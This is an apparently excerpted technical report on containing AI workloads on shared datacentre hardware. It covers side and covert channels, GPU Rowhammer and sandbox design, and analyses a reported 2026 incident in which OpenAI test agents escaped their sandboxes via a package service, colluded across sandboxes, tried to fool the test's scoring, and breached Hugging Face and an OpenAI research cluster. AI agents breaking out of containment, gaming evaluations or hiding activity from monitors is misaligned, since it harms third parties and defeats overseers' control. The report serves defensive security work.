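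Commands from the host to its GPUs would slow down too. If a Guillotine hypervisor delayed each command about as much as confidential mode did in Asad and Grunseid's test, generating text might take more than twice as long. Their remedy of recording the commands in advance could also help, because the hypervisor could check a recorded sequence once and then reuse it. The slowdown might therefore be modest for repetitive work on a few GPUs but very large for work that constantly moves data among many.

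Pooled CXL memory causes a different problem because a processor reaches it with ordinary loads and stores. The operator could therefore treat it as part of the model's own memory, with no hypervisor check on each access, but the fabric manager and the memory device would then become part of the trusted computing base. If the hypervisor cores used the same pool, a physical path would connect the model cores to some of the hypervisor's memory, and only table entries would block access. To preserve the physical separation, the operator would have to keep the hypervisor's memory off the fabric.

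Physical disconnection is also more complicated when hardware is shared. The switches would have to cut the NVLink and CXL cables as well as the network cable, because a host without a network connection may still be able to reach other machines' memory. Disconnecting one host's own cables mainly affects its tenant, but cutting power to a shared memory device or NVLink switch would stop other tenants' work, and flooding the building would destroy it.

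In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) criticise complete shutdown for this kind of collateral damage and propose circuits that slow a GPU down by degrees. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 and reduced resources such as the size and speed of its main cache. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% when a model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating text. When the cache was instead made eight times slower to respond, the pattern was roughly reversed. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a second.

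An operator who only suspects a problem could slow one model this way without disconnecting its neighbours. Slowing the model would give people more time to investigate, but it would keep all its permissions.

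## Leakage and interference through shared hardware

Two programs that cannot read each other's memory can still affect each other through hardware they share, which is why Guillotine would give a model its own caches. Tenants in a pooled datacentre often share memory controllers, switches, links and power, so one tenant's heavy use can delay another's requests. Owner tables, partitions and firewalls don't prevent this, because both tenants' requests are permitted.

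### Slowdowns, side channels and covert channels

The simplest effect is a slowdown, in which tenant B's program takes longer because tenant A is busy. In a side channel, A learns something about B's work from such effects without B knowing. In a covert channel, B cooperates with A by using the shared component in a pattern that carries a message.

Caches are the best-known source of side channels. A program gets data faster from a cache than from main memory, so it can time its own accesses to infer what another program sharing the cache has been using. *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025) lists many attacks that recovered cryptographic keys this way on ordinary processors.

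A single shared component can allow both interference and leakage. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied the part of an NVIDIA GPU that handles reads and writes. They ran programs under Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at once without dividing it into MIG instances. One program slowed a neighbour's matrix multiplication by up to 750 times on an A100 and 563 times on an H100. The same unit also carried covert messages between programs, and its timing revealed a complete encryption key.

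The size of a slowdown is a poor measure of how much information leaks. A tenant whose program runs 750 times slower can tell that a neighbour is busy, but not necessarily what the neighbour is doing. A covert channel may need only a tiny delay if the receiver can detect it reliably.

Covert channels matter most for containing AI agents. An agent without internet access could use one to pass data to a workload that has access, and a firewall on the agent's DPU would not detect the transfer. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in tests its agents communicated between separated sandboxes through shared hardware when asked to, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

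### Contention in a CXL switch

Guo, Shriver and Liu (2026), in *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling*, measured slowdowns on a working switched pool. They used XConn's Titan platform, which has a CXL 2.0 switch and a chassis for up to 12 memory modules. The hosts were Intel servers with two 32-core processors each, and a separate management board ran the fabric manager. They measured a delay of about 220 nanoseconds when accessing the pool, less than half of what Zhong and colleagues measured through a switch. The relative slowdowns are therefore probably a better guide to other systems than the absolute times.

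The switch delayed small requests when they competed with large ones. One program accessed 64 bytes at a time and waited for each access to finish. Another requested 4 KB blocks, each of which becomes 64 separate memory accesses. The competition made the first program's reads 6.9 times slower and its writes 3.8 times slower.

When two programs competed for as much bandwidth as they could get, the one making larger requests took nearly 98% of it. Two programs that both read 4 KB blocks shared the link evenly, at 10.6 gigabytes a second each. The switch mostly takes turns among waiting requests, so a program with more requests waiting gets more turns. It also hands out credits, which are permissions to send data, partly according to how much bandwidth each sender already uses. A tenant can therefore take bandwidth from its neighbours just by making larger requests.

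Programs on the same host also compete for the adapter that connects it to the switch. A program's accesses began to slow down when total traffic reached only 30% of the adapter's capacity. When traffic was close to capacity, read delay rose from 230 to 1,624 nanoseconds. The device's vendor told the researchers that the adapter spreads requests over its internal lanes without considering which program sent them.

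Limiting the hosts' total traffic did not always prevent congestion. Processors also fetch data they predict a program will need, and these extra requests could double the traffic reaching the memory's adapter. Bandwidth limits based only on what programs request would therefore be too high.

These results all measure contention, not the leakage of secrets. Guo and colleagues did not test whether one tenant could send another a message or identify its work. The delays are large enough to make both plausible, but the experiments don't show how fast or reliable such a channel would be.

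### Pausing programs to share bandwidth

Guo and colleagues also built a remedy, MemChannel, which briefly pauses programs that use more than their share of bandwidth. It divides time into windows of 100 microseconds and calculates how long each program may run in each window:

running time = window × min(fair share, demand) ÷ demand

Demand is the bandwidth the program would use if nothing paused it. A program that demands 20 gigabytes a second and has a fair share of 5 gigabytes a second runs for 25 microseconds, then sleeps for 75. A program that demands less than its share doesn't have to pause.

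Each host uses a small region of shared CXL memory to record how much traffic it sends through each component. To calculate the fair share, MemChannel adds up these figures for each component and compares the total with the component's capacity. If the total is too high, MemChannel reduces the share in proportion.

Guo and colleagues tested MemChannel with two scientific programs competing for a host adapter and two graph programs competing in the switch. The table gives the slowdowns under the heaviest competing traffic.

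| Program | Shared component | Slowdown without MemChannel | Slowdown with MemChannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bwaves | Host adapter | 7.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Roms | Host adapter | 8.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Betweenness centrality | Switch | 7.2 times | 3.1 times |
| PageRank | Switch | 4.2 times | 2.1 times |

The pauses added 1.7% overhead, and programs competing for the switch still used about 97% of its bandwidth under heavy load. Some of the remaining slowdown is unavoidable, because two programs that each need a whole link cannot share one at full speed.

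MemChannel works well for tenants who cooperate. The researchers prove that a program can exceed its fair share only slightly, however it behaves (by at most 2% over 10 milliseconds, for example). But the proof assumes that MemChannel is running, and MemChannel runs as a library inside the program it limits. A tenant who controls a host's operating system could remove the library or report false traffic figures. Sharing these figures could also create a side channel, since each host can see how much traffic the others are sending.

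An operator with hostile tenants would need the switch or the memory device to enforce the limits. Current CXL switches offer almost no way to program such rules.

### Leakage between GPUs

Contention on the links between GPUs can carry information too. The 2025 conference paper *Beyond the Bridge* demonstrated a covert channel between two NVIDIA V100 GPUs joined by NVLink. The sender and receiver programs ran on different GPUs without special permissions. A timed operation on the receiver's GPU took more than twice as long when the sender signalled a one as when it signalled a zero.

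The channel carried 33 kilobits a second. At that rate, an agent could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8 milliseconds but would need about nine months to send 100 gigabytes of model weights. The channel is therefore a serious risk to passwords and keys but a poor way to steal a large model.

Side channels between linked GPUs can reveal what a neighbour is running. In the peer-reviewed paper *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) identified the application on another GPU with high accuracy and extracted some settings of a machine-learning workload.

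The preprint *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports leakage over NVLink on P100 and V100 GPUs. The leak also occurred between two virtual machines, but the researchers had set up both on one server they rented. An attacker would first have to get a virtual machine on the same server as the victim. NVIDIA has since restricted access to counters that report link traffic. This removes one source of information, but programs can still time their own transfers.

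These are old GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues did not test NVLink switches. Two partitions in an NVL72 rack share these switches, and it is not known whether one can learn about the other through contention there.

Tenants who share one GPU have more hardware in common, and MIG does not divide all of it. *PAGE404* (2026), a preprint, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. Two tenants with separate MIG instances still shared hardware that helps move memory between the processor and the GPU, and could use it to communicate at 8,100 bits a second with a 4% error rate. One tenant could also distinguish the other's workloads with about 90% accuracy, and estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of about five tokens, but could not tell from this what the text said.

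In the peer-reviewed paper *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a side-channel attack on MIG's division of the cache. *Veiled Pathways* found a channel through frequency scaling, in which a GPU changes its clock speed. That channel works even if each tenant has separate memory.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Shared memory chips can let one tenant change another's data. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from the rows beside it and change their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, doesn't require permission to access the neighbouring rows, so page tables and owner tables don't prevent it.

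In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used ordinary user programs to produce the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory. They found eight on an A6000 workstation GPU and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Even so, one user could reduce the accuracy of another user's model when the two took turns on the A6000.

NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits with the data. On these GPUs, it can correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three.

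That advice worked until the next attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all use GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The attacker again needed only permission to run programs on the GPU.

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other GPUs were rented and the cloud provider offered no way to turn it on. With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full administrator control of the host after about four days of preparation.

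According to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing datacentre products where security matters most, and monitoring memory errors. OSG also reports NVIDIA's statement that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host.

An IOMMU can limit host takeovers that exploit memory errors, but it does not block them all. Lin and colleagues report one method that worked with the IOMMU on. It relied on a rare type of error, in which ECC miscorrects data, and they found only one such error. Their other method used more common errors but needed the IOMMU to be off.

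The researchers found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the kind NVIDIA uses in its large AI systems. This is reassuring, but a different access pattern might succeed. The immediate danger is to cheaper GPUs shared by several users, who may also have secrets to lose. GPUBreach, an attack from earlier in 2026, could steal cryptographic keys from GPU memory, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026).

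### What the remedies cost

Every remedy gives up some of the saving that justifies pooling.

Fixed shares guarantee each tenant a certain amount of a resource, whatever the neighbours do. Suppose tenants A and B each have half of a link that carries 20 gigabytes a second. If A uses only 2, B is still limited to 10, and 8 gigabytes a second go unused. MemChannel would let B use up to 18, but B's speed would then rise whenever A used less, so B could learn when A was working. Any system that lends out spare capacity has this problem. Fixed shares avoid it by leaving that capacity unused, but they work only in components that have been divided, as the attacks on MIG show.

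With separate time slots, only one tenant uses the component at a time, so tenants don't compete for it directly. MemChannel does not separate tenants this way, since programs on different hosts can run at the same time. Even strict slots can leak information at the handover. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that infers a neural network's structure from delays when a GPU switches between users. Time slots also don't prevent bit flips if both tenants' data stays in memory between turns. Clearing the caches at each handover would reduce leakage but take time. A slot is also wasted if its tenant has nothing to run.

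ECC's overhead is more predictable. On GDDR6 GPUs, it takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and can slow programs by up to 10%. It is worth using because it stopped the earlier attacks and makes the new one much harder, but it does not prevent leaks through side channels or covert channels. Stronger codes would use more memory and bandwidth. Memory chips that count accesses to each row could address the cause of the attacks, but would require new hardware.

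Giving a tenant a whole GPU removes the channels between users inside it. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the GPUThor researchers recommend this for tenants who don't trust each other. The article points out that this conflicts with the business of renting out shared GPU time. A tenant who needs only the smallest MIG instance would leave six of a B300's seven compute slices idle. GPUs in the same server also share the host's memory, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel through it that remains even when each tenant has a whole GPU.

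Giving a tenant a whole rack also means that it no longer shares hosts or NVLink switches with other tenants, though it still shares the datacentre's network, storage and power. A tenant who needs only eight GPUs, however, would leave 64 of the 72 in an NVL72 rack idle.

Pond's estimated saving was only 3.5% of server cost, so even modest waste of this kind could make a memory pool uneconomic. A pool reserved for one customer would save money only through variation among that customer's own machines, and those savings could easily be too small to cover the cost of the pool.

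Operators of large AI jobs can avoid most of these channels at little extra cost by using exclusive hardware, because a training run that fills several racks for weeks leaves few GPUs idle. Exclusive hardware is relatively much more expensive for small models and the machines that run agents' tools, which use only a fraction of a server and gain the most from sharing one.

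## When permitted software access crosses a hardware boundary: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Exclusive hardware closes most channels between tenants, but it does not limit the requests a workload can send to other software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face from machines with no direct connection to the internet. They got out by misusing a service that OpenAI allowed them to contact.

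### What the agents reached

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent's commands ran in a sandbox on a cloud machine. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package service, an internal server that stored programming libraries and could download new ones from the internet.

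Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

Two outside groups, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. The attackers seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

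These numbers are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. It reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

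In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach reports that four services were compromised. OpenAI's technical report describes exploitation of Hugging Face and one other service, so Alspach's count may include services that agents entered with exposed passwords rather than exploits. The agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

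OpenAI had earlier warnings. A team there noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July, after the agents' activity had brought down the package service, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The repairs had left the permitted connection in place, and the agents found another flaw in the same service.

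### Why hardware partitions were not on the route

The agents' requests left the sandboxes over an ordinary network. The agents did not need to read another tenant's memory or send anything to another tenant's GPU. An NVLink partition around the GPUs that ran the models and an owner table like Pond's on any memory the sandboxes used could both have worked perfectly throughout the attack.

Confidential computing would not have helped either, and might have hidden the agents' commands from OpenAI's security staff.

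A DPU or a Guillotine hypervisor would at least have been on the requests' route, but a rule that checked only the destination would have let them through because the package service was permitted. NVIDIA's claim that Sentry could have prevented the breach therefore depends on rules that could distinguish normal package requests from misuse.

### Computing a workload's reach

An invented example shows how much each kind of link contributes to a workload's reach. A company runs an AI workload on a partition of GPUs, and the workload can install software from a package service. The company also has a credential store, which holds passwords for its services, and an orchestrator, which starts jobs and assigns hardware to them. These systems have seven links.

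| From | To | Kind of link | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | GPU partition | Address | Read and write GPU memory |
| Workload | Package service | Permitted request | Install software |
| Package service | Internet | Permitted request | Download new packages |
| Package service | Credential store | Usable credential | Fetch passwords |
| Credential store | Orchestrator | Usable credential | Log in as administrator |
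| Orchestrator | GPU partition | Permitted request | Assign GPUs and redraw the partition |
| Orchestrator | Internet | Permitted request | Start jobs on a host with internet access |

To compute the reach, start with the workload and repeatedly add everything that the systems found so far link to:

R₀ = {workload}

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {every system that a member of Rₙ links to}

The first round adds the GPU partition and the package service. The second adds the internet and the credential store, and the third adds the orchestrator. A fourth round adds nothing, so the workload can reach all five other systems. The company can then remove links and repeat the calculation.

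| Links removed | What the workload can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | All five systems |
| Workload to GPU partition | All five systems |
| Every link to the GPU partition | Package service, credential store, orchestrator, internet |
| Workload to package service | GPU partition |
| Both of the workload's own links | Nothing |

Removing the workload's hardware link doesn't change what it can reach, because the orchestrator can give the GPUs back. Also removing the orchestrator's control over the partition stops the workload from reaching the GPUs, but not the internet. Removing only the service link cuts the workload off from everything except the GPUs.

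If the workload needs its packages, the company could keep the service link and remove the package service's connection to the internet. It would also have to remove the package service's access to the credential store, because another route runs through that store and the orchestrator. The workload could then reach only the GPU partition and the package service, and somebody would have to supply new packages another way.

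This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It treats the package service's links as the workload's own, which is true only if the workload can make the service use them on its behalf. A package service without flaws would only download packages. The result is therefore an upper limit on what the workload can do through the listed links.

A link missing from the list is a more serious problem, and credentials often create such links. In the July breach, agents used Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, which OpenAI could not have included in any list of its own systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the agents could run code, and recommends short-lived credentials with the fewest possible permissions. Each stolen credential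 then adds fewer links, and those links soon disappear.

Workloads can also reach each other through a shared service. Suppose the company gives a second workload its own GPU partition and access to the same package service. If one workload can see what the other stores or requests there, they can communicate even if the hardware keeps their GPUs separate. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service that OpenAI's agents used was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

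Reach also doesn't show what a model is likely to do. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But the remaining attempts could still use the links, as could anyone who runs the model without those instructions.

### Shared hosts, shared kernels

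Many companies manage their GPU clusters with Kubernetes, an orchestrator that runs containers on a group of hosts, which it calls nodes. NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* describes three teams sharing one L40S GPU. Each team gets a virtual cluster with its own management software. It can have administrator rights there without seeing the other teams' jobs. A scheduler guarantees each team about a third of the GPU and lets it use the rest when the others are idle.

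The teams' containers in these virtual clusters run on the same host and share its operating-system kernel. A program that exploits a kernel flaw to take over the host can read or change every container on it, whatever permissions the virtual clusters enforce. NVIDIA's description of the clusters as fully isolated refers to their management software.

GPUs add to the software that containers share. The GPU driver includes a large amount of kernel code, which every program that uses the GPU calls. The tools that make a GPU available inside a container also run with high privileges on the host. NVIDIA has published and patched flaws in its drivers and container tools, including some that could let a program escape its container. An attacker typically needs permission to run code or a container image on the host, and can gain control of that host if the attack succeeds. Operators can install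 the patches promptly, or give each tenant a virtual machine with its own kernel and driver so that a flaw in either does not immediately expose other tenants.

NVIDIA recommends shared nodes for trusted internal teams and private nodes for untrusted tenants. Private nodes also separate the tenants' networks and storage. But a trusted team may launch an AI agent without being able to predict what it will do. OpenAI's own staff, for example, started the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An operator should therefore treat agents that run code as untrusted tenants, even if everyone with an account on the cluster works for the same company.

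OpenAI has adopted a similar rule and now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. These are stronger than containers, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that OpenAI assigned to test its defences later escaped from several kinds of virtual machine, and OpenAI reported and fixed the flaws.

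The technical report gives some evidence for adding a network control outside the sandbox. In July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's separate network controls still blocked it from reaching the internet directly, and it got out only through the package service.

### Orchestrators, storage and the management plane

Private nodes don't separate tenants if the same orchestrator controls all their hosts. If one host holds a credential with broad permissions over the cluster, an attacker who takes over that host can use the credential to start jobs on the other hosts or read their passwords. At Hugging Face, the agents collected cloud and cluster credentials from the machines they had entered and used them to move into several internal clusters. Limiting each host's credentials to what that host needs would have made this much harder.

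Shared storage creates similar links. If two tenants can write to the same folder, one can leave messages for the other or change a program that the other later runs. Separate folders with separate permissions prevent this as long as the storage service is secure. Tenants who need common data, such as a large training set, can have read-only access to it.

Attacks on the management plane do more damage because they can add new links. If the orchestrator stores the fabric manager's credentials, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can redraw partitions or rebind pooled memory without exploiting a hardware flaw. OpenAI's summary of the July incident mentions no such change to its hardware, but the agents got administrator access to a whole research cluster.

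The management plane also includes supporting services such as metrics, logging and authentication. After July, OpenAI reduced its sandboxes' outside connections but kept some for these services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found flaws in almost every one of them, and each flaw gave the agents limited internet access. Makers of baseboard management controllers have also patched flaws that let someone on the management network bypass the login. Such a flaw could give an attacker control of a server beneath its operating system, so operators usually keep these controllers on a separate network.

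OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Operators of pooled hardware could protect partitions the same way, by storing the credentials that can change them only on machines that neither run workloads nor answer their requests. The orchestrator could still assign GPUs within a tenant's partition, but moving GPUs between tenants would need approval from a separate system. This would slow reassignment and so reduce the benefit of pooling.

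### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced a new design for its research clusters that assumes any single machine or service may already be compromised. It limits outbound traffic to a short list of destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except one that supplies stored copies of web pages. Two independent layers enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster.

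OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered the July tests. AI models now examine the agents' reasoning and commands, and alert staff to suspicious activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI replayed records of the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

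Better evidence comes from a real escape on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response was much faster than in July, but still too slow to stop a stolen password from leaving the network.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training after this and resumed it on 1 October without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the test agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice. The same tests also revealed the covert channels between sandboxes.

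### Disconnection or better configuration

Some security experts think OpenAI should have run such a test on a network with no route out. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says the right environment is completely air-gapped from the internet. Experts Alspach interviewed said much the same about models with the strongest hacking skills. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a talk by the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, who pointed out that OpenAI had isolated its agents with a software setting on shared cloud machines, not by unplugging a cable.

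Others blame the way OpenAI set up the test. In the same IT Brew article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy". In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells software for running development environments, argues that a badly built sandbox is easy to escape and that a proper one would have changed the outcome.

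He recommends a published scale that rates each sandbox control from 0 to 4. A control rates 1 if the program inside can ignore it, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator can reconfigure it. It rates 3 if the kernel enforces a limit that nobody can undo once it is in place, and 4 if the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for example because the sandbox has no network device. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2.

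Most partitions of pooled hardware would probably also rate about 2, because an administrator can redraw them. The top rating for a network is close to what Pilling recommends, so the two sides agree more than their wording implies. They differ mainly over whether an operator can make a service safe enough to leave connected.

Critics of OpenAI's configuration have a good case, because many of its workloads used the same credentials for the package service and its monitors did not cover the tests. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which a careful review of the settings would not have revealed. The September escape happened after two months of repairs, and later tests found flaws in almost every connected support service. This evidence favours removing the connection for tests that ask a model to hack with its safeguards off. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting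 harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents might still have taken over OpenAI's own research cluster, which would have been inside the gap with them. Vaughan wants to take power grids and water systems off the public internet. He would also forbid their operators to run AI inside, because an air gap protects only against AI systems outside.

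### What an agent loses offline

An agent without access to outside services can't install a new library, look up a current web page or use an online account. How much this matters depends on the agent's task. An agent that books travel can't do its job offline, but one that looks for flaws in a fixed set of programs can have everything it needs on local disks.

OpenAI has tried to make up for the loss of live internet access with what it calls an offline world, a large indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated sites. Agents can practise browsing there without affecting real websites, but the stored copies go out of date. OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet, which implies that some tests still do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Anthropic began restricting its newest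 models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

Disconnecting the people who work on the models is harder. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI datacentres off from the internet would practically require moving research teams to the datacentres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

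A disconnected site also has to replace services that cloud providers normally supply. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (Galpin-Swan, 2026) lists identity checks, monitoring, orchestration and audit among the systems that an organisation must build inside the boundary. Galpin-Swan works for DXC, which sells this kind of engineering, but the list is plausible. An agent could also attack any of these systems.

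RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites with strict partitions and data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such sites with proven technology, but warns that they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design is meant to protect trained models from hostile states, not to contain an agent.

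A diode that only lets data in could deliver packages and web pages while blocking any reply. The operator would then need another way to get results and security logs out, and an agent might hide a message in them. If an outside machine acted automatically on those results, the agent would again have a route to other systems, though a slower and narrower one.

Small experiments are the easiest to disconnect, because a few researchers can bring in the software beforehand and inspect the results on site. In a pooled datacentre, the operator would also have to take the test machines off any CXL or NVLink fabric they share with connected hosts, and give them their own orchestrator and management network. The test cluster could no longer use idle memory or GPUs from the rest of the datacentre, so the operator would have to buy enough hardware to meet the cluster's peak demand.
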